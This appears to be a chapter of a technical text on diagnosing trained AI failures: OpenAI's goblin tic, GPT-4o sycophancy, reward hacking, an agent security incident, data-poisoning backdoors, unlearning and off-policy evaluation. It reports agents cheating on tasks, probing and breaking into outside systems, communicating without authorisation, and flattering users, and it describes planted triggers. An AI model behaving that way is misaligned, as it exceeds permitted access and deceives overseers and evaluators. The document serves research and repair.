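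OpenAI carried out this kind of search when its models began mentioning goblins too often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

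ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. PC Gamer reported that mentions under this personality increased by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the mentions. But they kept increasing from one release to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

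OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A signal with no preference would do so in about half of them. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in scores was.

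The comparison does not show whether the signal favoured the words themselves or a whimsical style that often included them. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but OpenAI does not report doing so. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the preference extended well beyond two words.

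### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. It found that mentions had increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, and concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible, but some other part of the training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be a better test.

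Experiments on smaller models show that this kind of transfer can happen, but its extent varies a lot. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two models on answers that mentioned goblins, using one of 15 system prompts each time, and then tested them with other prompts. To measure how narrow the habit was, they subtracted its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts appeared mostly under those prompts. Across four behaviours, including flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), a habit spread further when the training prompt left the model's activations close to their usual state.

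Under a playful prompt, the goblin habit stayed fairly narrow, with a gap of 62 percentage points. The gap fell to 51 points when Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to train the model to respond under that prompt as it would with no prompt. The same preparation reduced the gap for flattery from 26 points to 6. The effect of a reward can therefore depend on earlier training, which is another reason to keep the full training history. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with example answers, whereas OpenAI's models learned it from rewards.

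Reusing the model's outputs can spread a habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain a tic, and the tic becomes more common in later outputs. Developers then use some of those outputs for fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Training data attribution might have led engineers to these examples. Removing them could have helped, but the reward would have remained in place to produce more.

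### The repair and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop required no retraining because the prompt that brought out most of them was no longer in use. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal on a list would also have discarded good examples.

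GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed it while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to talk about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also banned gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

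OpenAI's account includes no measurements from a model trained after the repair, so it does not show how well the repair worked. The company also changed the reward and the data together, so a fall in mentions would not show how much each change contributed.

### Finding a biased reward from the logs

The goblin investigation began with a habit that people had already noticed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could find such a habit from training logs without knowing what to look for. Their reward came from a language model that graded answers against written criteria, and they gave it a known bias:

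reward = ordinary grade + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to earn the bonus without giving better answers.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs. The preference for particular words took hold at about step 91 in one run and 116 in another, while self-praise took more than 450 steps in both its runs. Features that often accompanied good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. This may be relevant to the goblins, since a creature metaphor could easily appear in an answer that was also playful in the way OpenAI wanted.

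The detection agent could see the step number, prompt, answer, total score and grading criteria, but not the separate bonus. Its best version found the start of the problem in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that checked responses one at a time missed three of the six. A single mention of a goblin in a response looks harmless, so it helps to compare early outputs with late ones. Wang and colleagues tested only one bias at a time, but a real grader may have several that interact.

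### Several changes at once

In the GPT-4o case of April 2025, OpenAI could not trace the problem to one reward. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the model update had combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

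For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. After any one change, the honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher, so each change would pass if tested alone. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Removing any one of them would put the honest answer ahead again, so engineers who removed the changes one at a time could blame the whole failure on whichever they tried first.

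OpenAI tested the combined model as well, but not for flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the release on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. The company could roll back without knowing which change was responsible because it still had the old model.

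The previous version was more balanced, so the update had clearly made the problem worse, but this does not show that the update created the tendency. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 open models. They gave each model a moral question and a verdict it had supposedly already reached. They measured how much more likely the model was to abandon that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

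Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the extra probability of giving in rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, after the developers added instruction data. Post-training typically raised or lowered this extra probability by about 0.11. A developer who examined only the finished model could therefore blame the last reward for a tendency the model already had.

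Later training had more effect on which questions a model gave in on. For the open model Tülu 3 8B, using a checkpoint from its own preference training to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a related model trained from the same starting point removed only 19%. A similar model is therefore a poor substitute for a developer's own lost intermediate checkpoints.

### OpenAI's training review after the Hugging Face incident

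Rewards can also encourage much more dangerous behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a difficult security test and broke into outside systems, largely to look for answers. To find out why, OpenAI used AI monitors to examine millions of rollouts from training and evaluation, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reported the results in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises them and describes the changes that followed.

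| Behaviour | Trend during training | OpenAI's explanation | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | Rose | Successful cheats earned reward | Graders that also assess how the model did the task |
| Probing systems outside the task | Rose | Some tools and tasks were broken, and probing sometimes earned reward | Reward for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
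| Unauthorised communication between agents | Roughly flat overall, but serious cases rose sharply | The habit spread from training in which agents were allowed to collaborate | Training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |

In one rollout, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. As with the goblins, OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication was learned in one condition and spread to others. Developers should measure the severity of such communication as well as its frequency, since the overall rate alone would have shown little change.

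OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires their reasoning to be monitored during all reinforcement learning with tools. It is also setting thresholds for when to intervene during a training run, and strengthening its filters against AI-written training data that could reinforce bad behaviour.

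### What a rising rate shows about cause

When a behaviour becomes more common during training, something in the training has probably encouraged it, but the increase does not show which reward was responsible. The later tasks might have been harder or more often broken. The model might also have learned to work longer on each task, which gave it more opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI found that agents in the security test were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked.

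Examples of rewarded cheating are stronger evidence, because they show that training reinforced the behaviour at least some of the time. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of rollouts on the same task like the one it made for the goblins. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in the security test, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research (2026) did not check this part of OpenAI's account.

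Broken tasks are a plausible cause because GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that it cannot complete honestly. If all eight fail, they receive the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If one succeeds by cheating, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and the seven honest failures have an advantage of about −0.4, so training makes only the cheating attempt more likely. Rewarding the model for reporting that the task is broken gives it an honest way to earn reward.

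OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the security test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. This suggests that very difficult tasks brought out the misconduct, though it does not show where the models learned it.

An experiment can test the effect of a reward more directly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks in which cheating could earn reward. They then tested it on new tasks with contradictory requirements, which it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of tasks, but only slightly on two others, one of which was mostly writing tasks. The result shows that rewarding a bad behaviour can teach it, but not how much of the behaviour in OpenAI's much larger models came from the same cause.

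Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the principles during the programming training. OpenAI's new graders may do better if they check for cheating on tasks where cheating earns a reward, instead of only rewarding good conduct on other tasks.

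Such checks may not have to cover every rollout. In a small experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker gave correct answers and cheats the same reward, and ordinary training raised the reward while making correct answers less common. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the rewards, correct answers became more common and cheats less common. The model had only half a billion parameters, and the researchers had defined in advance which responses were cheats. Cheats are harder for OpenAI's graders to identify, because developers sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

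## Retraining when only part of the harmful data has been found

To stop the goblin habit, OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but a word filter can miss examples that teach the same habit in other words. Similarly, the refund shop's engineers might search the transcripts for "approved" and correct those where staff paid on an unverified claim, but miss the ones where the customer wrote "your colleague said it was fine". If they then retrain, the agent can learn the same habit again from the transcripts they missed.

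Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem its name and definition.

### How it differs from unlearning for privacy

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. In corrective unlearning, the training data contains a harmful set H, and the developers have identified only a part of it, F. The fraction identified is

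γ = (number of examples in F) / (number of examples in H).

The aim is to remove the effect of everything in H while knowing only F. Goel and colleagues, who write α instead of γ, judge a repair by the model's accuracy on the kinds of input the harmful data affects and, separately, its accuracy on all other inputs.

Most earlier work on unlearning was about privacy. When a customer asks a company to erase their data, the company knows all the data it has to remove, so γ is 1. Retraining from scratch without that data gives the right result by definition, and researchers mainly look for methods that get close to that result with less computation. When γ is below 1, retraining is no longer the standard to match, because the examples nobody identified are still in the data. A method that matched retraining exactly would fail in the same way.

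Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training examples are corrupted, and the developers find 80% of them. Removing those 800 leaves 200 corrupted examples among 49,200, or about 0.4%, down from 2%. If the harm were proportional to the share of bad data, the retrained model would do about a fifth as much harm as the original. But if the corrupted examples have a pattern in common, 200 may be enough for the model to learn it, and the retrained model could be as bad as the original.

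Developers rarely know γ, because they don't know how many harmful examples they have missed. They can estimate it with a random audit. If they carefully check 5,000 of the 50,000 examples and find 100 corrupted ones, there are probably about 1,000 in total, and γ is about 10%. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified examples come from an audit like this and are therefore representative of the rest. The examples found by the shop's word search would not be representative, because the transcripts it missed are worded differently.

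### Partial removal in image classifiers

Goel and colleagues ran their tests on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They mainly used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 50,000 small training images each, and corrupted them in two ways. The first was to add a small white patch to some images and change the labels of those images to a single category. The patch became a trigger, so the model put any picture containing it into that category. The second was to take half the images from each of two similar categories, such as cats and dogs, and swap their labels. In the main tests, the corruption affected 1% of the training images, except for the label swaps in CIFAR-10, which affected 10%.

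With the trigger, retraining on the remaining data did not improve the model when γ was below 80%. At 80%, only 100 of the 500 corrupted images were left, or 0.2% of the data, and the trigger still worked. In the example above, 200 would be left, so retraining would probably fail there as well. With swapped labels, retraining improved the model steadily as γ rose, but developers had to identify most of the corrupted images to get a good result. Three methods that also train on the remaining data but need less computation did not solve the problem either.

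The exception was a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which removed the trigger when γ was only 10%. For each weight in the network, SSD compares two sensitivities:

importance ratio = sensitivity of the loss on F to the weight / sensitivity of the loss on the remaining data to the weight

SSD then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios, without further training. This took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. SSD worked on the patch because the network stored the link between the patch and the wrong category in a small number of weights. A few of them had ratios as high as 800, and a small sample of the corrupted images was enough to find them. SSD did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs in the test with swapped labels. That confusion was spread over many weights that the model also needed for other things, and no weight had a ratio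 above 200.

Even with the trigger, SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points. It was also very sensitive to its settings, and the published results use the best of many combinations.

The pattern was similar on PCam, a collection of medical scans that a model must classify as showing cancer or not. Retraining failed to remove a trigger until developers had identified most of the corrupted scans, while SSD removed it when they had identified only a few. SCRUB, another method, also did well on PCam, although it had failed on the CIFAR images. SCRUB pushes the model away from the wrong label, and when there are only two labels, this pushes it towards the right one.

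### Why some corruption comes back

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains these differences by the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. A trigger is highly regular, so a model can learn it from a few leftover images and then apply it to every picture with the patch. Random labelling errors have no common pattern, so a model can only memorise them one by one, and a leftover error does little damage beyond its own image. Swapped labels fall between the two.

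By this account, the refund habit is closer to a trigger than to random errors. The transcripts all train the agent to pay when a customer mentions an approval, and the agent can apply that rule to new claims. If the shop's data instead contained a few hundred unrelated typing mistakes in refund amounts, finding 80% of them might remove most of the harm.

Methods designed for one kind of corruption often fail on another. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD for triggers, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Schoepf and colleagues tried Potion on less regular corruption, it badly damaged the model, because it searches for a small group of weights responsible for the corruption and random errors have no such group.

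Their own method, REM, gives the corruption somewhere else to go. It has four steps:

1. Add new units with random weights to the network.
2. Train the original part of the network to stop giving the corrupted answers on F. This also harms its general accuracy.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to restore that accuracy. The examples in F all use the same path through the new units, so that the network relearns the corruption there.
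4. Delete the new units.

The missed examples are still in the data during the third step, but the network should store what it learns from them mostly in the units that REM deletes. In a trigger test with γ at 50%, the original part of the network gave the planted answer for 99% of the corrupted images before the repair and for about 10% afterwards, the rate expected by chance with ten categories.

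Schoepf and colleagues used the same numbers as the example above, with 1,000 corrupted images in CIFAR-10. The table averages their results over three kinds of corruption and ten values of γ, from 10% to 100%.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35% | 90% |
| Retraining on the remaining data | 54% | 90% |
| Potion | 49% | 53% |
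| REM | 81% | 91% |

REM used the same settings throughout, which matters because a developer who has found only some of the harmful data may not know what kind of corruption it is. However, REM needs the whole training set, and the developers must be able to add units to the model.

### Finding the rest from one failure

Developers can also try to raise γ by using what they know to find more of the harmful data. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known examples are few and the corruption is hard to detect. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this difficulty by starting from a failure of the trained model instead of from known harmful examples.

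One method starts with a test image that the model gets wrong because some of its training images are corrupted. It uses an influence function to estimate how much each training image contributed to the wrong answer. It then relabels, blurs, rotates or recolours the test image and recalculates the influences after each change. The influence of corrupted training images drops after nearly every change, while that of clean images follows no consistent pattern. The method flags the training images whose influence keeps dropping, and the developers retrain the model without them.

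Li and colleagues tested this on three kinds of attack on each of two datasets. They counted a repair as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Their method succeeded in all six cases, while the best alternatives succeeded in three. It also flagged many clean images. In the CIFAR-10 test with a visible patch, only 18% of the flagged images were corrupted, and in some other tests the figure was about 3% or lower. The retrained classifiers lost little accuracy, but a shop with only 5,000 transcripts might not be able to spare so many good ones.

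One result suggests that γ is an incomplete measure. The method found only 19% of the CIFAR-10 images corrupted by Witches' Brew, an attack that alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct. Retraining without those 19% stopped the attack completely, but when Li and colleagues instead removed the other 81%, the attack still worked every time. The 19% caused all the harm, so finding the right images mattered more than finding most of them. But another attack, which hides a faint pattern across the whole image, persisted unless they removed nearly all the corrupted images.

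The search also worked better when it started from a failure than from a known corrupted training image. In CIFAR-10, removing the set found from a corrupted training image left the attack fully effective. In a test on larger images, the share of flagged images that were actually corrupted rose from 49% when the search started from one failure to 67% when it started from five. These results are a good reason to keep the exact inputs from several incidents. A shop that saved only the agent's final messages would have nothing to start the search from.

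### Repair without a removal list

Developers may have deleted the harmful examples, or may no longer have any of the training data. Two recent methods can work without the examples, but each needs a substitute for them.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, use a gradient saved at the end of training. The loss on the whole dataset is the sum of the losses on its parts, so

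gradient on F = saved gradient on all the data − gradient on the remaining data.

RELOAD uses this difference to take one step that makes the model worse at reproducing F. It then resets the weights most closely tied to F and fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. In a test with 100 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it restored high accuracy even when γ was 10%.

RELOAD does not need a copy of F, which is useful for privacy, but someone must already have found the harmful examples and separated them from the rest of the data. Otherwise the difference between the two gradients would be zero. Developers must also have saved the gradient, which takes up about as much space as the model because it contains one number for every weight.

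Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need neither the training data nor a list. Their method, CUTS, starts with a small set of new examples that imitate the suspected corruption. The developers fine-tune the faulty model on these examples to make the fault worse, then move the weights in the opposite direction:

repaired weights = faulty weights − s × (worsened weights − faulty weights)

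The number s controls the size of the correction. For a trigger, CUTS uses the smallest s at which at most 1% of the new examples still produce the planted answer.

Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS on CLIP, a pre-trained image model that they had fine-tuned on corrupted data. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly wrong, CUTS raised accuracy from 76% to about 95%, compared with 98.5% for a model trained only on the clean examples. It also removed triggers almost completely. On networks without pre-training, it recovered on average only about a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling errors, CUTS improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images improved it by 5.2.

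The main weakness of CUTS is that developers have to guess what kind of corruption the data contains. The shop could write transcripts in which staff pay on unverified claims, fine-tune the agent on them until it pays even more readily, and subtract the resulting change in its weights. That might work if such transcripts had caused the habit. To remove a hidden trigger, the engineers would have to know what it was. CUTS also requires access to the model's weights.

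### What is known about language models

All these successful repairs with partial or missing lists were in image classifiers. Newatia and colleagues also tested RELOAD on a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on a different task. They made the model forget some of the fictional authors it had learned about, and they knew exactly which ones to remove. RELOAD worked when they removed 1% of the authors, but at 5% and 10% the model also lost much of its general usefulness.

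Many unlearning methods fail even with a complete list of the harmful data, which is also a reason to doubt that they will transfer easily to a partial list. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight methods every planted example in tests on image classifiers and language models. None could undo every type of attack. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that, with all the harmful data identified, results on image classifiers varied greatly with the type of attack. A developer who uses an unlearning method instead of retraining therefore risks both working from an incomplete list and failing to remove the effects of the examples on it.

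Retraining a language model can succeed even when a small part of the harmful data has not been found. In Rosser and Lee's test with planted financial advice, finding 97% of the harmful data was enough.

The number of harmful documents left behind may matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

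These results apply directly to a partial clean-up, because retraining on partly cleaned data is the same as training for the first time with the leftover documents in it. If 100 leftover documents are harmless and H contains N documents, then developers need

N × (1 − γ) ≤ 100, or γ ≥ 1 − 100/N.

To leave only 100 planted documents, developers would have to find 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. Removing 95% of the harmful documents is therefore little reassurance unless the developers know roughly how many are left. The figure of 100 is only a rough guide because it comes from one simple behaviour, and other behaviours may take more or fewer documents to learn.

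Adding harmless data does not reliably make up for harmful data that hasn't been found. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on planted examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed.

Further training on clean data alone may help more. In a test where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, this training slowly weakened the effect. The speed depended on how the planted examples had been distributed in the earlier training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their planted behaviours would last through the full post-training of a commercial model, and some hidden behaviours do survive safety training.

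## Learning from past decisions when the log omits how they were made

A company that cannot trace a failure to particular training examples may still have a log of what its system decided and how the decisions turned out. It can retrain the system on that log to make the successful decisions more likely. This is difficult because the log contains outcomes only for the actions the old system took, which it did not choose at random.

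Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on loan applications, and an approval succeeds if the borrower repays. Half of the applications are easy cases, such as those from people with steady jobs, and half are hard ones. The system approves 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones. Approvals succeed 90% of the time in easy cases and 30% of the time in hard ones.

| | Applications | Approvals | Successes |
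|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 420 |

The raw success rate of approvals is 420 out of 500, or 84%. If the lender approved everyone, 450 of the easy loans and 150 of the hard ones would succeed, for a success rate of only 60%. An engineer who saw only the raw rate might wrongly advise the lender to do this. The raw rate is too high because easy cases make up 90% of the approvals but only half of the applications. A log ten times as long would have the same mix, so its raw rate would still be too high.

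### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation means using records of an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would perform. Its basic method, inverse propensity scoring, needs four things from each record: the context x, the action a, the reward r and the propensity p, which is the probability with which the old system chose that action. With n records, the estimated value of a new rule π is

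(1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ.

Here π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that the new rule would take action aᵢ in context xᵢ. If the new rule approves everyone, this is 1 for every logged approval and 0 for every logged rejection, so the rejections drop out of the sum.

Dividing by the propensity makes up for how rarely an action appears. The old system approved a hard application one time in ten, so each approval has to stand for ten applications. More generally, an action appears in the log with probability p and has weight π/p when it does, so on average it contributes

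p × (π/p) × average reward = π × average reward.

The old system's tendency to favour some decisions cancels out, leaving the reward the new rule would earn. For the lender, this gives the correct estimate of (405/0.9 + 15/0.1)/1,000, or 60%.

Suppose the lender knows only that the system approved 50% of applications overall. The estimate becomes (420/0.5)/1,000, or 84%, because weighting every approval equally leaves the mix of easy and hard cases unchanged.

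The correction makes the estimate noisier because the estimate then depends heavily on 15 hard loans that succeeded. The standard error is about four percentage points, compared with about one if the lender approved all 1,000 applications and waited for the outcomes. Engineers often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias.

The method works well when the log is good. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN homepage. The system picked a story at random a third of the time and recorded the context, action and propensity at the moment of each decision. In a two-week test, one part of the page got over 25% more clicks than with the editors' ordering. The same log could also be used to compare many other rules for choosing stories without trying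 each one on readers.

### When the propensities are wrong or missing

A log can pair one action with the propensity of another. MSN's editors sometimes replaced the system's choice with breaking news, and a typical log would record the editors' story, possibly alongside the probability of the system's original choice. The refund shop could create the same fault if staff cancelled some of the agent's refunds and the log stored the final result instead of the agent's decision.

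Agarwal and colleagues simulated this fault by overriding 10% of the actions in MSN training data. They trained a new rule on the altered data and estimated its performance from that data, and again from later, correct data. The two estimates differed by a factor of three, compared with less than 5% when the log was correct.

If nobody saved the propensities, engineers can estimate them from how often the old system took each action in similar cases. The lender's system approved 450 of 500 easy applications and 50 of 500 hard ones, so the estimated propensities for approval are 0.9 and 0.1. Strehl, Langford and Kakade tested this approach on a month of advertising data in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010). They estimated each propensity from how often an ad had appeared on a given page, and treated any value below 0.05 as 0.05 to limit the weights.

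Strehl and colleagues trained a model with weights on 35 million page visits and tested it on later ones. Its estimated click rate was 1.32%, compared with 1.11% for picking at random among the ads that had appeared on the same page. In a smaller test, a model trained without weights and free to choose any ad had an estimated click rate of zero. It often chose ads that the old system had never shown on that page, and the researchers found its choices implausible. The limit on weights makes these estimates too low to compare directly with the old system's actual click rate of 2.13%, so the study does not show that the weighted model would beat the old system.

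Estimated propensities can work even if the old system made no random choices. For example, if a system always shows one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, it shows each with probability 0.5 over the two days. But this works only if Monday's visitors are similar to Tuesday's.

### Doubly robust estimates

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, add a second safeguard. They train a model to predict the reward of the new rule's action in each case, then use the logged outcomes to correct the predictions:

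(1/n) Σ [r̂ᵢ + mᵢ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)/p̂ᵢ]

Here r̂ᵢ is the predicted reward, p̂ᵢ is the estimated propensity, and mᵢ is 1 if the old system took the action the new rule would take and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the propensities are right but the lender's model predicts an 84% chance of success for every applicant. The easy approvals produced 27 more successes than predicted and the hard ones 27 fewer. The correction is (27/0.9 − 27/0.1)/1,000, or −24 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 60%. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the outcomes match the predictions on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60%. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero.

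In one of their tests, a program learned to recognise handwritten digits when it was told only whether one randomly chosen answer was right for each image. It misclassified 64% of new images with inverse propensity scoring and 9% with the doubly robust method. The propensities were known exactly in this test, so the improvement came from reducing noise, not from correcting errors in the log. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proposes a version for logs without propensities, which also needs one of the two models to be correct.

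The lender's two chances to be right may not be independent. If the log omits both the propensities and which cases were hard, engineers can estimate only an overall propensity of 0.5 and an overall success rate of 84%. The same missing information makes both estimates wrong, and the doubly robust estimate is also 84%.

### When the log omits the reasons for a decision

Recording the probability of each decision, called its propensity, can partly make up for not recording the reason for it. If the lender recorded the propensity of each approval, 0.9 or 0.1, but not which cases were hard, it could still work out that approving everyone would succeed 60% of the time. It could not evaluate a rule that treats hard cases differently, because it could not tell which cases were hard.

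Features, the facts a system uses to decide, can also change after the decision if the log only links to them, as with the shop's refund policy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the browsing history in 20% of the MSN training records, the estimates from training and testing differed by a factor of 1.2. Removing users' demographic details raised this to 2.4. The largest difference, a factor of 8.7, came from adding a feature that marked which story the system had chosen. A model can learn to rely on such a feature in training, but the feature will not be available when the model has to choose.

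Microsoft's system also saved what engineers needed to replay each decision exactly. Agarwal and colleagues found the cause of one faulty MSN model only after they could replay decisions this way.

Missing outcomes do more harm when they are not missing at random. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates can be biased when the chance that data is missing depends on the unseen outcome. Suppose hard loans take longer to succeed, and the lender closes its log with 10 of the 15 successes still to come. Counting those 10 loans as failures lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. Microsoft's system reduced this kind of bias by waiting the same length of time for every outcome.

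When people made the past decisions, there is usually no propensity to record, and they may have used information missing from the log. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues study this problem in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the file, so released defendants may be more likely to return than jailed defendants whose files look the same. Medicine has a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to research from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients, so a diagnostic method's accuracy among those patients may not hold for everyone.

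The lender's estimate of 60% assumes that the system chose among the hard cases at random. Suppose a loan officer chose them instead, after talking to each applicant, and only 10% of the rejected hard cases would have repaid. Approving everyone would then succeed 51% of the time, but the log would be the same, so the estimate would still be 60%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives a range of answers when decision-makers knew more than the log contains. For the lender, the widest range runs from 42%, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 92%, if every one would have repaid. A single answer requires two assumptions: that the recorded information accounts for any link between the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of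 expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts always decide some cases the same way.

### Actions the old system never took

Suppose the lender's system had rejected every hard application. The log would contain 405 successes from 450 approvals, and the estimated value of approving everyone would be (405/0.9)/1,000, or 45%. The true value is still 60%. The missing 15 percentage points come from hard loans that would have succeeded, and reweighting cannot recover them because the log contains no hard loans.

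Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimator effectively gives every untried action a reward of zero, however long the log is. Zero is the worst possible score when rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best possible score when rewards are penalties that range from −1 to 0. In one of their examples with penalties, training could select a rule with a true value of −0.7 over one with a value of −0.1, because the worse rule took untried actions at least 60% of the time. The refund shop could make this mistake if its agent's only reward were a penalty for wrongful refunds, because any action missing from the log would then look faultless.

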